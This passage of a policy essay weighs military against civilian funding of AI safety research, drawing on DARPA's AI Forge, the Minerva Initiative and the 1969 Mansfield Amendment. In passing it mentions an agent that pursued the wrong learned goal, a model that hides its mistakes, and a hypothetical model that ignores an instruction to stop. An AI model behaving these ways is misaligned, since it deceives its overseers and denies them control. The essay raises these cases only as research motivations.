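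For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit of one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk that people accept in daily life. His design target was 10,000 times stricter, or one in 100 million. Engineers turn limits like these into requirements for equipment. On one common scale, a safety function at the lowest level may fail once in every 10 to 100 times it is needed, and one at the highest level only once in every 10,000 to 100,000. The builder then prepares a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a specific use and setting.

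Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have kept this vocabulary and dropped the limits, a practice they call "safety revisionism". Google DeepMind, for example, describes using a safety case to help set a target, but a safety case is supposed to show that a system meets an existing target. Other developers promise that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining one or giving a probability. Companies also rely on general tests of a model's abilities, whereas aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, because no test could show that vehicles in general are safe.

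Khlaaf and Myers West argue that talk of an arms race with China gives defence officials an excuse to accept more risk, and that military secrecy makes the results hard to check. They cite Task Force Lima, which the Department of Defense set up to work out how to evaluate large AI models for military use and later replaced with a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". They also warn that military standards influence civilian ones, so weaker tests could spread to policing, energy and border control. The preference for speed in the Department of War's 2026 strategy is the kind of trade-off they feared.

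The nuclear comparison has limits. Starr proposed his numbers for power stations, not weapons, so they are a weak precedent for how a democracy decides what risks its army may take. Such numbers are also hard to verify for AI. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, in conditions like those of real use. Those conditions are difficult to reproduce when an enemy is looking for new ways to make the system fail.

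The paper is weakest where it dismisses concerns about AI systems' own aims as speculative, even though the agent that ignored the coin had learned the wrong goal. Safety thresholds define how safe a system must be, but someone still has to find out how to meet them.

Khlaaf and Myers West's argument favours civilian funding less clearly than it first appears to. They want to preserve the military's traditional safety standards, and they mainly blame AI companies and AI safety organisations for eroding them. They make the same complaint about the UK AI Security Institute, a civilian body. They want legislatures, courts and the public to agree on acceptable risks before anyone tests a system. A government could arrange this whichever agency paid for the research.

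### Whether a civilian funder can pay

NSF had a budget of about $9 billion in 2025. For 2026 the White House asked Congress to cut it by about 57%, to $3.9 billion. Congress instead approved $8.75 billion in January 2026, about 3% less than the year before. NSF also cancelled more than a thousand active grants in 2025, many of them on subjects the new administration opposed.

NSF still has plenty of money for AI safety if it chooses to spend it that way. Matching the first round of Britain's Alignment Project would cost about $36 million, or 0.4% of NSF's budget. If the budget had been $3.9 billion, the share would still have been less than 1%, although every other field would have been competing for the rest. Reliability is the harder problem, because a researcher who hires a doctoral student needs several years of funding, and the cancellations in 2025 showed that an NSF grant, like a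 defence one, may not last that long.

A civilian funder's share of a field can also shrink without a large cut to its budget, if military spending grows faster. In 1976 NSF paid for 69% of basic research in academic computer science. By 1985 its share had fallen to about 31%, well below the Department of Defense's. Terry Winograd, a Stanford computer scientist, published his essay on military funding in 1984, near the end of that shift, when a computer scientist who refused military money was giving up the field's largest source of support. The essay appeared in the newsletter of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group founded in 1981. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) describes the group's first decade. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists later told The Village Voice that when money is tight, most people lack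 "the luxury of categorically excluding an entire agency funder". Alignment researchers in 2026 can also apply to charities and companies, so they give up less by refusing defence money than Winograd's colleagues did.

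## The case for joint programmes and conditions on military money

Researchers can accept defence money on conditions, instead of taking it on the agency's usual terms or refusing it. People who favour this option think the source of the money matters less than who chooses the projects and what the researchers must agree to. Suppose the Department of War pays for two identical studies of why a model hides its mistakes. Civilian scientists pick the team for the first study, and that team publishes everything, while a defence official picks the team for the second and decides what it may publish. On this view, the first study is close to one funded by an NSF grant, and researchers should not treat the two studies alike just because the same department paid for both.

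American social scientists argued with the Pentagon about joint programmes and conditions on military money in 2008, over the Minerva Initiative. The main test of this approach in AI safety is AI Forge, which DARPA and NSF announced in June 2026.

### How AI Forge began

The White House proposed the programme in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. DARPA would lead it, in collaboration with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Department of Commerce's AI testing body. The White House's reasons were largely military. It argued that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output, which makes the model's behaviour hard to predict and advanced AI hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake (archived in AGORA, 2025). In a CNAS (2025) commentary on the plan, Caleb Withers welcomed this reasoning. He thought national security agencies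 should send "a demand signal" for interpretable, controllable and robust systems instead of passively buying whatever companies make.

In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop to agree on the research problems. DARPA lists the participants as eight leading AI companies, chief AI officers from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies, and other government officials. It does not list university researchers, who were to do the work, or civilian users of AI such as hospitals.

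On 1 June DARPA published 15 problems in interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, and asked universities what they could contribute. Under DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), each university had three weeks to send a single response with its leadership's approval, and individual professors could not apply. DARPA received nearly 130 responses. They are weak evidence of the "urgent, nationwide demand" for the programme that DARPA took them to prove, because each was at most eight pages long and committed the university to nothing.

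Supporters also reposted a letter from the programme's manager, *Launching University RFI and Critical AI Challenges Report* (Marge, 2026), on LessWrong, an online forum that many alignment researchers read. They called AI Forge a crucial step toward getting alignment research "deployed into government and military applications". AI Forge has an advantage here over AE Studio's AICRAFT pilots because it brings together the companies that train the military's models and the agencies that buy them.

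### Who chooses the projects

DARPA promised a forum of universities, companies and government representatives that would "fund, guide, and manage" the research. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a guide from the contractor that runs the forum's website, sets out how the forum picks a project:

1. Riverside Research, the forum's administrator, sends a call for proposals to member universities. Each university may submit one five-page abstract on one problem.
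2. A Governing Council decides which teams to invite to a "Pitch Day", where they present their ideas.
3. The council chooses the winners.
4. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winning university.
5. The team works for 12 months and demonstrates its results to the council.

The council therefore makes the important decisions, but the programme does not appear to have published the council's members or voting rules. The list of government sponsors gives some idea of the balance. Nine of the 13 entries are parts of the Department of War, including the Army, Navy, Air Force and Cyber Command, two are for the intelligence agencies, and only NSF and CAISI are civilian. If every sponsor had one vote, those two could not block a decision. NSF may have more influence because it helped to design the programme, but outsiders cannot check this.

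CAISI is also a weaker civilian counterweight than its place in the Department of Commerce suggests. The government has since renamed it, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists duties that include evaluating AI capabilities that may threaten national security, working with defence and intelligence agencies on evaluations, and helping to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards. Researchers who want an agency to represent the interests of patients or schoolchildren would have to rely on NSF.

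DARPA tells the companies that taking part will "expand national security credibility" and let them "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. There is good reason to include the companies, because academics need their models and expertise, but a company that helps decide how to verify AI is also helping design the tests for its own products. Debates about military funding tend to miss this conflict of interest, and putting civilians in charge of the council would not remove it.

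### The terms, and the results so far

DARPA expected to make several awards a year. It had advertised that each could reach $3 million or more, but in the first cycle the forum capped budgets at $1.5 million, including overhead, and asked teams to estimate their computing needs separately. Matching the first round of Britain's Alignment Project would take 24 awards at that cap. However, DARPA promises university teams access to models and computing power on the scale that leading companies use, which few academic grants can offer.

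Only US universities and military academies may lead a project, and lead researchers must be citizens or permanent residents. National laboratories cannot take part even as partners. Because each university gets one entry per cycle, its administrators may have to choose among researchers before the council sees any proposals. An unusual idea must also get past those administrators, which weakens a common argument for DARPA, that a single manager can back a project nobody else likes.

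The forum expects teams to release their work under a permissive open-source licence. It encourages Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute software, including for profit. DARPA's June call was slightly less open, requiring universities to share intellectual property with other forum members and describing open licensing as preferable.

The forum does not appear to have announced any awards. In late August its website listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. DARPA's contractor now lists the first cycle as closed. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine problems in four areas for the second cycle. The new area, AI assurance, includes the question of whether people can justify continuing to trust a system for a particular mission as conditions change. So far the evidence covers only AI Forge's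 rules, so nobody can yet tell how the council applies them.

### The Minerva Initiative

Minerva has a longer record. Robert Gates, then secretary of defense, set it up in 2008 to pay universities for social science that would help the Pentagon understand strategically important regions. It began with $50 million, and its grants typically lasted three years. Gates's original themes included China's military, Iraqi and terrorist perspectives, and religion and ideology.

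Many scholars supported the programme, but the American Anthropological Association objected to how it was funded. In a public letter in 2008, the association suggested transferring the funds to another body, such as NSF. It did not ask the government to stop funding research on these subjects.

Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist at George Mason University, predicted that if the Pentagon centralised the study of culture and terrorism under its own control, it would hear only from "academics who have no problem taking Pentagon funds". Those academics might differ from their colleagues in their beliefs about war, Islam or American power, and the Pentagon would then mistake the views of a self-selected group for those of the whole profession. On this argument, military funding could harm the military itself, because commanders would get bad advice.

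The Pentagon gave the anthropologists part of what they wanted. It shared the programme's first funding with NSF, which issued its own call for proposals on "National Security, Conflict and Cooperation" and reviewed the applications. This changed who judged that part of the research and widened the subject, since a study of how hostile groups learn to cooperate would fit NSF's title more easily than Gates's list of themes. But applicants still had to write about national security, and the Pentagon was still a sponsor. Scholars who refused any connection with it had no more reason to apply than before, so NSF's review could reduce the bias that worried Gusterson but not remove it. It is unclear whether the review changed the researchers' conclusions.

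The arrangement with NSF did not last, and the Pentagon became Minerva's only funder. Critics kept finding problems that better review would not have solved. In 2014 the journalist Nafeez Ahmed worried that studies of mass mobilisation could help the military target peaceful activists. In 2015 Charles King complained in *Foreign Affairs* that such funding encouraged scholars to treat the Boston Marathon bombing as a security problem and to leave the Sandy Hook school massacre to police and psychologists. Reviewers could not have corrected this by rejecting weak studies of bombings, because nobody had been invited to propose studies of school shootings.

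In early 2025, during wider government cuts, the Department of Defense terminated Minerva grants and told researchers that it was "no longer offering the Minerva University Research Competition". Civilian review had ended long before the programme did, and the department could end either when it chose. Transferring Minerva to NSF, as the anthropologists had suggested, might not have saved it, because NSF was also cancelling grants that year.

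### What each condition can do

The Minerva dispute and the rules of AI Forge suggest five conditions that a researcher or university could attach to military money.

**Civilian peer review** answers the objection that defence officials will reward usefulness to their own agency over scientific merit. It also gives some protection to proposals whose likely findings would embarrass a commander. But reviewers can judge only the proposals submitted, so they have little influence over the list of problems that officials and companies wrote beforehand. Review also doesn't address the objection of Steve Potter, the neuroscientist who did not want the Department of Defense to get credit for his work, because a project that reviewers rate highly brings its sponsor more credit than a poor one. AI Forge does not meet this condition because NSF's usual reviewers do not choose the winners, although its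 council may take technical advice.

**A ban on classified work** keeps secret projects off campus, so students can discuss their research with anyone and other scientists can check it for mistakes. AI Forge requires every project to qualify as fundamental research, so it meets this condition for now. However, DARPA's June call also asked each university whether it could support classified research, which suggests that some sponsors may want such work later. A ban would not satisfy someone who, like Norbert Wiener, does not want missile engineers to have the results at all.

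**Freedom to publish** is a separate protection, because a funder can restrict results that are not classified. A team might find that a model the Department of War has just bought sometimes ignores an instruction to stop. The department would then have an obvious reason to delay the paper, even though hospitals using the same model would want to see it. The fundamental research rule should protect the team, but the forum's guide for applicants contains no explicit promise that researchers may publish. DARPA's call mentions "publication restrictions" as an example of government terms that might delay a university's signature. A cautious university would ask for a written right to publish in its subcontract, though the sponsor could still decline to fund the team's next project.

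**Open licences**, which DARPA's CLARA programme also requires, address the fear that a contractor will keep a safety tool the public paid for. AI Forge teams must disclose any existing intellectual property they build on, including material they cannot license freely, but an open tool that depends on a closed component may still be useless to outsiders. Open licences also raise a problem of principle, because they let weapons makers use the software.

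**A separate administrator** can spare a university from dealing directly with a defence agency. If it had authority over renewals, it could also protect researchers from the pressure Benjamin Kuipers described, in which a programme officer asks for a more military project at each renewal. At AI Forge, Riverside Research sends out calls and negotiates subcontracts, but the council picks the projects, so having a separate administrator is mostly a convenience.

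AI Forge protects openness much better than it protects independence, probably because the sponsors give up relatively little by allowing openness in basic research, while independent selection would take away their control of the programme.

Two other terms may matter as much as these five. The first is who writes the research questions. All five conditions apply after someone has decided what the programme is about, and for AI Forge that happened largely at the January workshop. The chatbot researcher whom DARPA would turn away would gain more from adding university scientists and civilian users to the next workshop than from another promise about publication.

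The length of the grant also affects how freely researchers can work. An AI Forge project lasts a year, and DARPA plans to revise the list of problems every six months. A team that wants to continue must fit its work to a new list, perhaps twice before its first project ends. DARPA has a fair reason to revise the list often, since AI changes quickly. But the revisions also give sponsors frequent chances to move researchers toward applications, even if no one asks for a military example. A five-year award with the same licence and reviewers would leave researchers much freer.

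### Objections to joint programmes

Some people who want a civilian channel would object that a joint programme draws NSF into a military mission. NSF's announcement of AI Forge gives them some support. In it, Erwin Gianchandani, who heads NSF's technology directorate, looked forward to pairing companies and universities with "the use cases surfaced by the intelligence community" and expected the work to benefit "U.S. national security and, ultimately, all Americans". NSF normally lets applicants choose which public benefit to claim, but here it has agreed to a list that starts from what defence and intelligence agencies need.

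The direct cost to NSF is probably a tiny share of its budget. The larger risk is that officials will point to AI Forge as NSF's contribution to AI safety and see no need for a separate civilian programme. NSF's name may also reassure researchers who would have hesitated to take a grant from DARPA alone, although the council that picks the projects may be mostly military. NSF could reduce both problems by running its own call for proposals on the same three subjects, with no national security requirement.

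The opposite objection is that civilian conditions make the research less useful to the military. DARPA justifies AI Forge by pointing to needs that companies neglect, such as systems that must act faster than people can supervise them or move between levels of classified information. University researchers who work only on unclassified problems cannot study those settings directly. They may end up with general-purpose tools that companies would have built anyway, and rival armed forces can use those tools too because they are open. The list of problems already includes checking the work of AI systems that do chemistry, biology or space science, which has little connection to combat.

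This objection is strong against a programme meant to deliver equipment, but weaker against basic research. A team can use ordinary software tasks to learn how to trace an agent's mistake to its cause, and a group with security clearances can later adapt the method to military data. The Pentagon funds that second step separately, as 6.2 (applied) research. Open tools do help rivals, but secrecy would keep the tools from most of the American companies and hospitals that could find flaws in them.

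Dilution is a more serious danger for the programme's survival. A defence agency has to justify its budget to people who want military results, and each condition that attracts academics makes those results harder to show within a year. AI Forge has an advantage over Minerva here because the companies and agencies that helped choose its problems have a stake in the answers. This arrangement leaves civilians with little say, but it may help keep the programme funded.

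## The Mansfield Amendment and the fall in military research money after 1969

Congress can also put conditions on military research money. In 1969 the Mansfield Amendment barred the Department of Defense from funding research that had no specific military use, and by the mid-1970s the department's funding of university research had fallen by nearly two-thirds. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal spending for Congress, checked how the department had applied the law and found that the law's direct effect was small. Supporters of civilian funding can cite the episode as a precedent for taking research out of military hands, and supporters of defence funding can cite it as a warning about what happens to science afterwards, but both arguments depend on the law having caused the fall.

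### The law and the reasons for it

The Mansfield Amendment is named after Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader and a Democrat from Montana. Section 203 of the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 91-121* (1969), approved on 19 November, barred the Defense Department from spending its research money for fiscal year 1970 on any project or study without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

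Mansfield thought civilian agencies should pay for research that had no such link. According to the National Academies' *Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, a history of federal support for the field, Congress passed his amendment during the Vietnam War, when the public was increasingly worried about the "military-industrial complex" and the military's domination of academic science.

Other politicians were worried about waste rather than the independence of universities. In 1968 the House Appropriations Committee objected that the Defense Department had enough spare money to commission studies "on a myriad of topics", some with little apparent connection to military matters. A senator with the same concern could vote for the amendment without sharing Mansfield's view of the military's role in science.

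The division of labour that Mansfield wanted had been official policy for 15 years. GAO's *Need to Strengthen Management Control Over the Basic Research Program*, an audit of Air Force research, explains that a 1954 executive order made NSF increasingly responsible for general-purpose basic research and directed other agencies to support basic research closely related to their missions. The deputy secretary of defense therefore said that section 203 changed nothing, but in practice it changed a good deal. The Air Force's research office had interpreted the old policy broadly and had not recorded why it supported each project. The new law required a separate justification for every project.

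### What the auditors found

In December 1969 the deputy secretary ordered the services to state each project's military purpose in writing and to end any project that had none. The following April Mansfield asked GAO to find out how they had done this. GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, finished that June, describes a review with no common standard. The department never defined "direct and apparent" or "specific military function", and an official in its research directorate told the auditors that it should not set specific criteria. It was difficult to decide how much relevance the law required, and officials in the services said that nearly any project could look relevant if someone used the right phrases.

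Each service therefore devised its own test. The Navy gave its reviewers a list of nine functions, from surveillance to "Navy environment". The Army's office in Durham, North Carolina, which funded university research, approved any work it expected to improve military equipment. ARPA, as DARPA was then called, wanted at least one potential military application. Its officials saw no need to list military functions because they thought a clear description of the work would make the function obvious.

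The agencies reviewed about 6,600 basic research projects and disqualified 434 of them:

| Service or agency | Projects reviewed | Projects disqualified | 1970 money in disqualified projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 1,579 | 64 (4.1%) | $0.4 million |
| Navy | 2,493 | 219 (8.8%) | $4.6 million |
| Air Force | 1,896 | 151 (8.0%) | $3.9 million |
| ARPA | 403 | 0 | 0 |
| Defense Atomic Support Agency | 258 | 0 | 0 |

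Only 220 of the 434 projects had any money from fiscal year 1970. Their total was $8.8 million, about 2% of the $379 million available for basic research. The services could not recover $6.6 million of this because it was for projects they had already funded or for work in their own laboratories. They cancelled plans to spend the remaining $2.2 million.

GAO warned that one year's funding understates the loss because the services paid for long projects in instalments. The 72 Air Force projects that had $3.9 million in funding in 1970 had received nearly $19 million in earlier years, and many would probably have received more in later years.

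Reviewers usually rejected a project because a civilian agency was responsible for the subject or because the research was too far from any application. The Navy had spent 14 years and $256,000 on a study of how diet could prevent tooth decay. It dropped the study because most sailors did not stay in the Navy long enough. The Air Force stopped supporting work on a better rabies vaccine because it considered this a job for the National Institutes of Health, which was already funding the same researcher. The Air Force also ended a study meant to help aircraft avoid swans migrating over Chesapeake Bay, on the grounds that only naturalists would benefit.

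These decisions are easy to defend under the law. Decisions about physics and astronomy depended much more on who reviewed the projects. The first two levels of Navy reviewers rejected five of 200 general physics projects, but 47 were eventually rejected. In astronomy, an Air Force review team rejected 88 projects, and a senior official reinstated 73. He thought the team had missed possible uses in communications and surveillance because none of its members were astronomers. The team had also rejected any project to which even one member objected. Army headquarters reinstated 14 of 28 projects that the Durham office had rejected and told the auditors that Durham had been too strict.

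An alignment researcher would face the same uncertainty if Congress revived the 1969 wording. One reviewer could approve a study of how neural networks store concepts as a step toward reliable target recognition, and another could reject it as work that NSF should fund.

### The weaker wording of 1970

The strict wording lasted for one year's budget. The Senate wanted to repeat it for fiscal year 1971, but the House bill had no such clause, and House negotiators argued that narrow interpretations of relevance were harming basic research. According to Physics Today's *Prospects for physics support continue to deteriorate*, the compromise allowed the department to fund a project if the secretary of defense thought it had "a potential relationship to a military function or operation". The new wording replaced "direct and apparent" with "potential", dropped the word "specific", and left the judgment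 to the secretary.

Mansfield called this "worse than would be the elimination of the amendment totally". He argued that the Constitution obliged Congress to set basic policy, and that Congress was handing that job to the department. He was right that the new clause restricted very little, since a secretary can find a potential military use for almost any research. Having no clause would at least have avoided the appearance that Congress was imposing a limit.

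Even the strict version had left the decision to the department. Its staff decided what "direct and apparent" meant, and two agencies decided that it excluded nothing. To get what Mansfield wanted, Congress would have had to define the terms itself or appoint someone outside the department to apply them. GAO had recommended a modest step in that direction, with the White House budget and science offices helping to write common guidance.

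### The fall of nearly two-thirds

The best evidence on what happened next comes from *Retreating from Science*, a paper by the economists Gross, Sampat and Zhang (2026). They describe the Department of Defense as one of the largest funders of American university research between 1945 and 1970, and the most important in the physical sciences and engineering. By the mid-1970s this funding had fallen by nearly two-thirds, and it never fully recovered. The full paper is generally open only to subscribers, and the public abstract gives the direction of the later effects but not their size.

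*Retreating from Science* follows scientists who were early in their careers in 1970 and compares those with defence funding to their peers. It also compares patents in the technology areas most exposed to the cuts with patents in less exposed areas. Its references include a register of government-funded patents and data linking patents to the scientific articles they cite. The study probably uses these links to identify what it calls "science-linked" inventions.

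They find that universities ended up with fewer scientists, trained fewer PhDs and produced less research. Early-career scientists with defence funding were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went to industry. Some of them became more likely to patent, so their departure had some benefit. But overall, the cuts appear to have reduced science-linked innovation in related technologies and narrowed the American lead in fields that defence money had driven.

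The cuts also hurt the armed forces. Fewer people with doctorates went to work in the defence industry. In the technology areas most exposed to the cuts, science-linked defence patents increased at first, perhaps because researchers who had left universities turned to applications, and then declined over a long period. According to Science for the People, Pentagon officials were rebuilding their relationships with universities by 1980, partly because they worried that they had less control over long-term research.

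These results support the argument that armed forces benefit from basic research even when it has no known application. They are weaker evidence about which agency should pay for it, because the economists measured the effects of a cut in military money that civilian money did not fully replace. A scientist who lost a Navy contract but received an equally large NSF grant might have stayed at the university and trained the same students.

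Defence-funded researchers also need to be compared with peers in their own field. Physicists relied heavily on the military, and physics was losing money from other agencies at the same time. If the defence-funded group contained many physicists and their peers were mostly biologists, the difference between the groups would partly reflect those other agencies' cuts to physics.

### How much of the fall the law can explain

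GAO's 2% is a share of one year's basic research money, including money for the military's own laboratories, while the economists' two-thirds covers only universities, over several years. But a gap remains even under generous assumptions. The Durham office initially judged that 78 of its 487 university projects, or 16%, were not relevant enough. If every service had been equally strict, headquarters had reinstated nothing, and the rejected projects were of average size and lost their money permanently, the law would explain about a quarter of the fall.

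The amendment also had effects beyond the rejected projects. In April 1970 the Navy decided to drop its entire programmes in fundamental physics and elementary particle physics. Managers who had to justify every new project and renewal in writing presumably stopped proposing some of them. The paperwork continued after the strict wording was gone, because the Air Force adopted its own regulations requiring a written record of why each project suited the Air Force better than another agency.

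Some of this caution came from the mood in Congress. In *A Conversation with Dorothy Gilford* (2007), a former Navy research official recalls a congressman announcing, "The honeymoon with basic research is over." She says the push for military-oriented research began then, and she decided not to recommend any project without a statement of its relevance to the Navy. She links the change to a budget that was either flat or falling, though she could not remember which.

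Budget cuts hurt military research more than the Mansfield Amendment did. Early in 1970 Donald MacArthur, a senior Pentagon research official, told Physics Today that the amendment would take away less money than that year's 13–15% cut in basic and applied research. The magazine warned that fundamental physics was still among the most vulnerable fields and might absorb most of the cuts.

The timing also suggests that the law was not the main cause. Europhysics News (1971) called 1967 the last of the "fat" years for American physics, two years before Congress passed section 203. Congress cut NSF's basic research programmes, which section 203 did not cover, by $95 million, or 19%, in an economy drive of the late 1960s, according to Time. The Nixon administration cut federal support by 20% or more in areas such as radio astronomy and some cancer experiments, which section 203 did not require.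 Time's *DuBridge's Exit* reports that the president's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, resigned after failing to reverse the trend. He cited his age, but his friends said he was dismayed by attacks from fellow scientists.

The war put pressure on military research both on campuses and in Congress. Physics Today's *The last crisis of US physics* (2026) describes physicists clashing with a powerful antiwar movement on their campuses. Scientists who refused military money also reduced the total without any decision in Washington. Congress punished some of the universities where opposition was strongest. The 1970 act that weakened Mansfield's wording also barred research grants to colleges with a policy of keeping military recruiters out.

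The law therefore probably explains a few percentage points of the fall directly, plus an unknown amount by encouraging caution. Gross and his colleagues attribute the fall to "political pressures", which is a much better explanation than the amendment alone. The budget that accompanies a new relevance test would help predict the test's effect on AI safety research.

### How far NSF filled the gap

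Mansfield's plan required civilian agencies to take over the research that the military dropped. GAO supported this and noted with approval that NSF had asked for more money for 1971 partly to continue good projects that defence and other agencies were abandoning.

In physics, NSF replaced less than a third of the money lost from other agencies. Carl York, a White House science official, said at a meeting in November 1970 that four agencies supplied 99% of federal money for university physics departments: the Department of Defense, the Atomic Energy Commission, NASA and NSF. According to Physics Today, NSF's budget had risen by $16.2 million from 1969 to 1970, while the other three had fallen by $51.3 million. This left physicists with $35.1 million less, before accounting for inflation.

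NSF's increase was nearly twice the $8.8 million held by the projects that the services disqualified across all fields. It was probably enough to offset the direct effect of the Mansfield Amendment, but it was too small to offset the budget cuts at three agencies, two of which the law did not cover.

At the same meeting William Koch, director of the American Institute of Physics, explained why a modest cut could do so much harm. There were about 14,300 physicists with doctorates, and universities had added 1,300 more in 1970. Funding had to grow by 8–9% a year, after inflation, to pay the newcomers. If it grew by 4%, about half of them would not find jobs. Federal support for academic science had recently fallen by about 5% in real terms, yet heads of physics departments reported drops of 15–40% in measures ranging from graduate admissions to faculty hiring. Established professors kept their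 posts, so students and young researchers bore most of the loss. This fits the economists' finding that early-career scientists left.

Any growing field is vulnerable in the same way. If a government decided to move AI safety research from defence to civilian funding, it would need to increase the civilian budget first. A funding gap of even two or three years could drive out the doctoral students the new programme was meant to support.

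### ARPA and artificial intelligence

AI researchers had more reason than most to fear the Mansfield Amendment because they relied heavily on one military agency, ARPA. In the 1960s, ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, mostly at MIT and Stanford, according to historian Thomas Haigh's column *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* in Communications of the ACM.

ARPA's leaders began to demand military usefulness before Congress did. The agency's director told a House committee that he and his deputy had reviewed every project in late 1967 and early 1968, asking whether each would make a real difference to the military. If a project would not, they wanted it redirected toward defence where possible. He said section 203 reinforced the criteria ARPA was already using and forced the agency to put its reasons in writing.

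This could explain why ARPA disqualified none of its 403 projects, but GAO was not convinced. ARPA had used fewer levels of review than the services and interpreted the law more broadly. The auditors questioned a project at two universities to build computer tools for behavioural scientists, which they thought belonged at NSF. ARPA had spent $4.1 million on it and planned to spend another $5.5 million. At least in behavioural science, ARPA seems to have passed its projects because it was lenient, not because it had already removed the irrelevant ones.

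The auditors sometimes misjudged relevance. Their review of Air Force research listed a $261,000 project on the automatic analysis of English sentences among those that did not appear closely related to the service's mission. The researchers wanted computers to condense, index and translate text, and the Department of War now pays AI companies for models that do all three.

Edward Feigenbaum, who led an ARPA-funded AI project at Stanford, described the Mansfield Amendment's effect on researchers to Aspray (1989), in *An Interview with Edward Feigenbaum*. Before the amendment, his proposals were "little more than a handshake", and he could change direction in the middle of a year without asking. Afterward, he and his colleagues tried to explain the military value of their work, a subject they knew almost nothing about. ARPA's staff found these explanations silly and began writing their own,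 which they attached to the proposals inside the agency without showing the researchers. Students later obtained the statements under the Freedom of Information Act and confronted the researchers, who said they had never heard of the uses described.

So at first the law changed the paperwork but not much of the research. Feigenbaum still called it "the end of Eden", because he thought bureaucracy at ARPA began to grow then. He also called it "only one tiny little nail", with many more to follow.

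In about 1970 or 1971, ARPA's director, Steve Lukasik, began asking what the agency had recently gained from AI research. Researchers answered with a long document covering work from computer vision to speech. Feigenbaum thought his own program, Dendral, made the difference. It worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements about as well as an expert chemist. In about 1972, Lukasik told a meeting of ARPA's researchers that a normal project's funding fell to zero after five years, but that AI was a long-term investment.

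ARPA also started a large new AI programme after the law passed. In 1971 it committed $3 million a year for five years to software that could understand continuous speech. One year's funding exceeded the $2.2 million in planned spending that all the services together had cancelled under section 203. The programme had fixed targets, including a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and one team's system came close to meeting them and may have exceeded them. But nobody had settled the details of the tests in advance, and ARPA's managers and the researchers disagreed about the result. The agency ended the programme without paying for a planned second phase.

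By then the pressure came from critics of AI as much as from Congress. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a sceptical survey of the field for a British research council and was especially harsh about robotics. An American panel that included leading AI researchers raised some of the same questions, and George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in the mid-1970s, drew on its findings. According to the National Academies, DARPA moved money from robotics to research directed at military missions. This hurt SRI, a California institute that had invested heavily in robots.

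### Whether AI research shrank

There is little evidence that AI funding in the United States generally collapsed between 1974 and 1980. Popular histories often call these years the first "AI winter", in which disappointed governments withdrew their money. According to the National Academies' history, ARPA's funding of the three main university laboratories, at Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford, did not "cease or even diminish much", though the agency demanded more reports and more tangible results. Feigenbaum remembered the Heilmeier years as rough, but recalled at most small cuts to his own budget.

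Haigh goes further and argues that the field grew steadily throughout the supposed winter. The main professional group for AI researchers in the United States had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Its parent society grew by less than 50% from 1969 to 1978, so the growth of computing alone doesn't explain the increase. Haigh suspects that the idea of a winter comes from the few elite laboratories that had received ARPA's easiest money, whose members later wrote most of the memoirs.

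A student could join the group without a research grant, so 2,000 new members are evidence of interest in the field rather than of funding. Haigh also dates the restriction on ARPA to a 1973 law, although GAO's audit shows that ARPA was already reviewing its projects under the 1969 law. Neither history gives ARPA's yearly spending on AI for the 1970s, which is needed to settle the question. Most likely, the field as a whole grew, the main laboratories kept most of their money on stricter terms, and robotics and speech research lost funding.

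Civilian money supported some of this growth, but little of it came from NSF. Feigenbaum recalled that NSF grants in the 1960s were typically $25,000 to $35,000 a year, and $75,000 at most. His ARPA budget grew in steps from about $200,000 to $800,000, so he would have needed at least ten of the largest NSF grants to replace it. NIH could pay on that scale. It supported a shared computer for AI in medicine and related research at Stanford, which together were easily worth $1 million a year, and over time it gave Feigenbaum's work more than ARPA did. NIH's peer review was strict, and each renewal took him about half a year of work.

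Few other AI researchers could turn to a civilian agency with that much money and an obvious use for their work. NSF and other civilian agencies had 15 years to take over, but in 1984 the Department of Defense still supplied 73% of federal funding for basic AI research.

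## Whether the funder changes what researchers study

The Mansfield Amendment required the armed services to write down why they wanted each research project. Outsiders could soon use those statements to check whether military money was changing what scientists studied. Leslie (1993) recounts in *The Cold War and American Science* that graduate students at Stanford organised a course in which they compared the military's descriptions of about a hundred projects with the professors' own. They also surveyed the professors and interviewed defence officials. Stanton Glantz and Norm Albers, who worked on the study, published its conclusions in *Science* in 1974.

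The students had entered a bitter campus argument. Opponents of the Vietnam War accused professors of helping to fight it, while the professors' defenders said the Department of Defense simply paid for the best science. Glantz and Albers concluded that the scientists were pursuing scientific questions, but that the military was still getting what it wanted.

### What the Pentagon bought at Stanford

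The study covered all 111 Pentagon contracts at Stanford that were active on 9 February 1971. Of these, 96 were for research and worth $12.6 million, and 15 were for development and worth $1.5 million.

A research proposal went through two reviews at the same time and had to pass both. Referees chosen by the National Academy of Sciences and its research council judged its scientific merit. Scientists in a military laboratory judged whether the results would help with the equipment they were working on.

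The laboratory scientists worked from a chain of needs. If foot soldiers had trouble reaching their commanders, the Army wanted better communications equipment. That equipment would need very low-power circuits, so the Army's research office looked for someone to study them, and Stanford held a contract to do so. The Stanford professor did not have to know about the rest of the chain, much of which the military kept secret.

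As a result, professors and sponsors often described the same project differently. William Spicer was studying the electronic properties of semiconductors whose atoms have no regular arrangement. In its file, the Army connected this work to light-sensitive surfaces in night-vision devices. Spicer objected that "absolutely no connection" could be made. The Army research office's chief scientist understood why Spicer saw it that way, but disagreed. "Basic research, like beauty, is in the eye of the beholder," he told the students. Spicer later acknowledged that his work might conceivably help with night vision, but thought this was no more likely than if NSF or NASA had paid for it.

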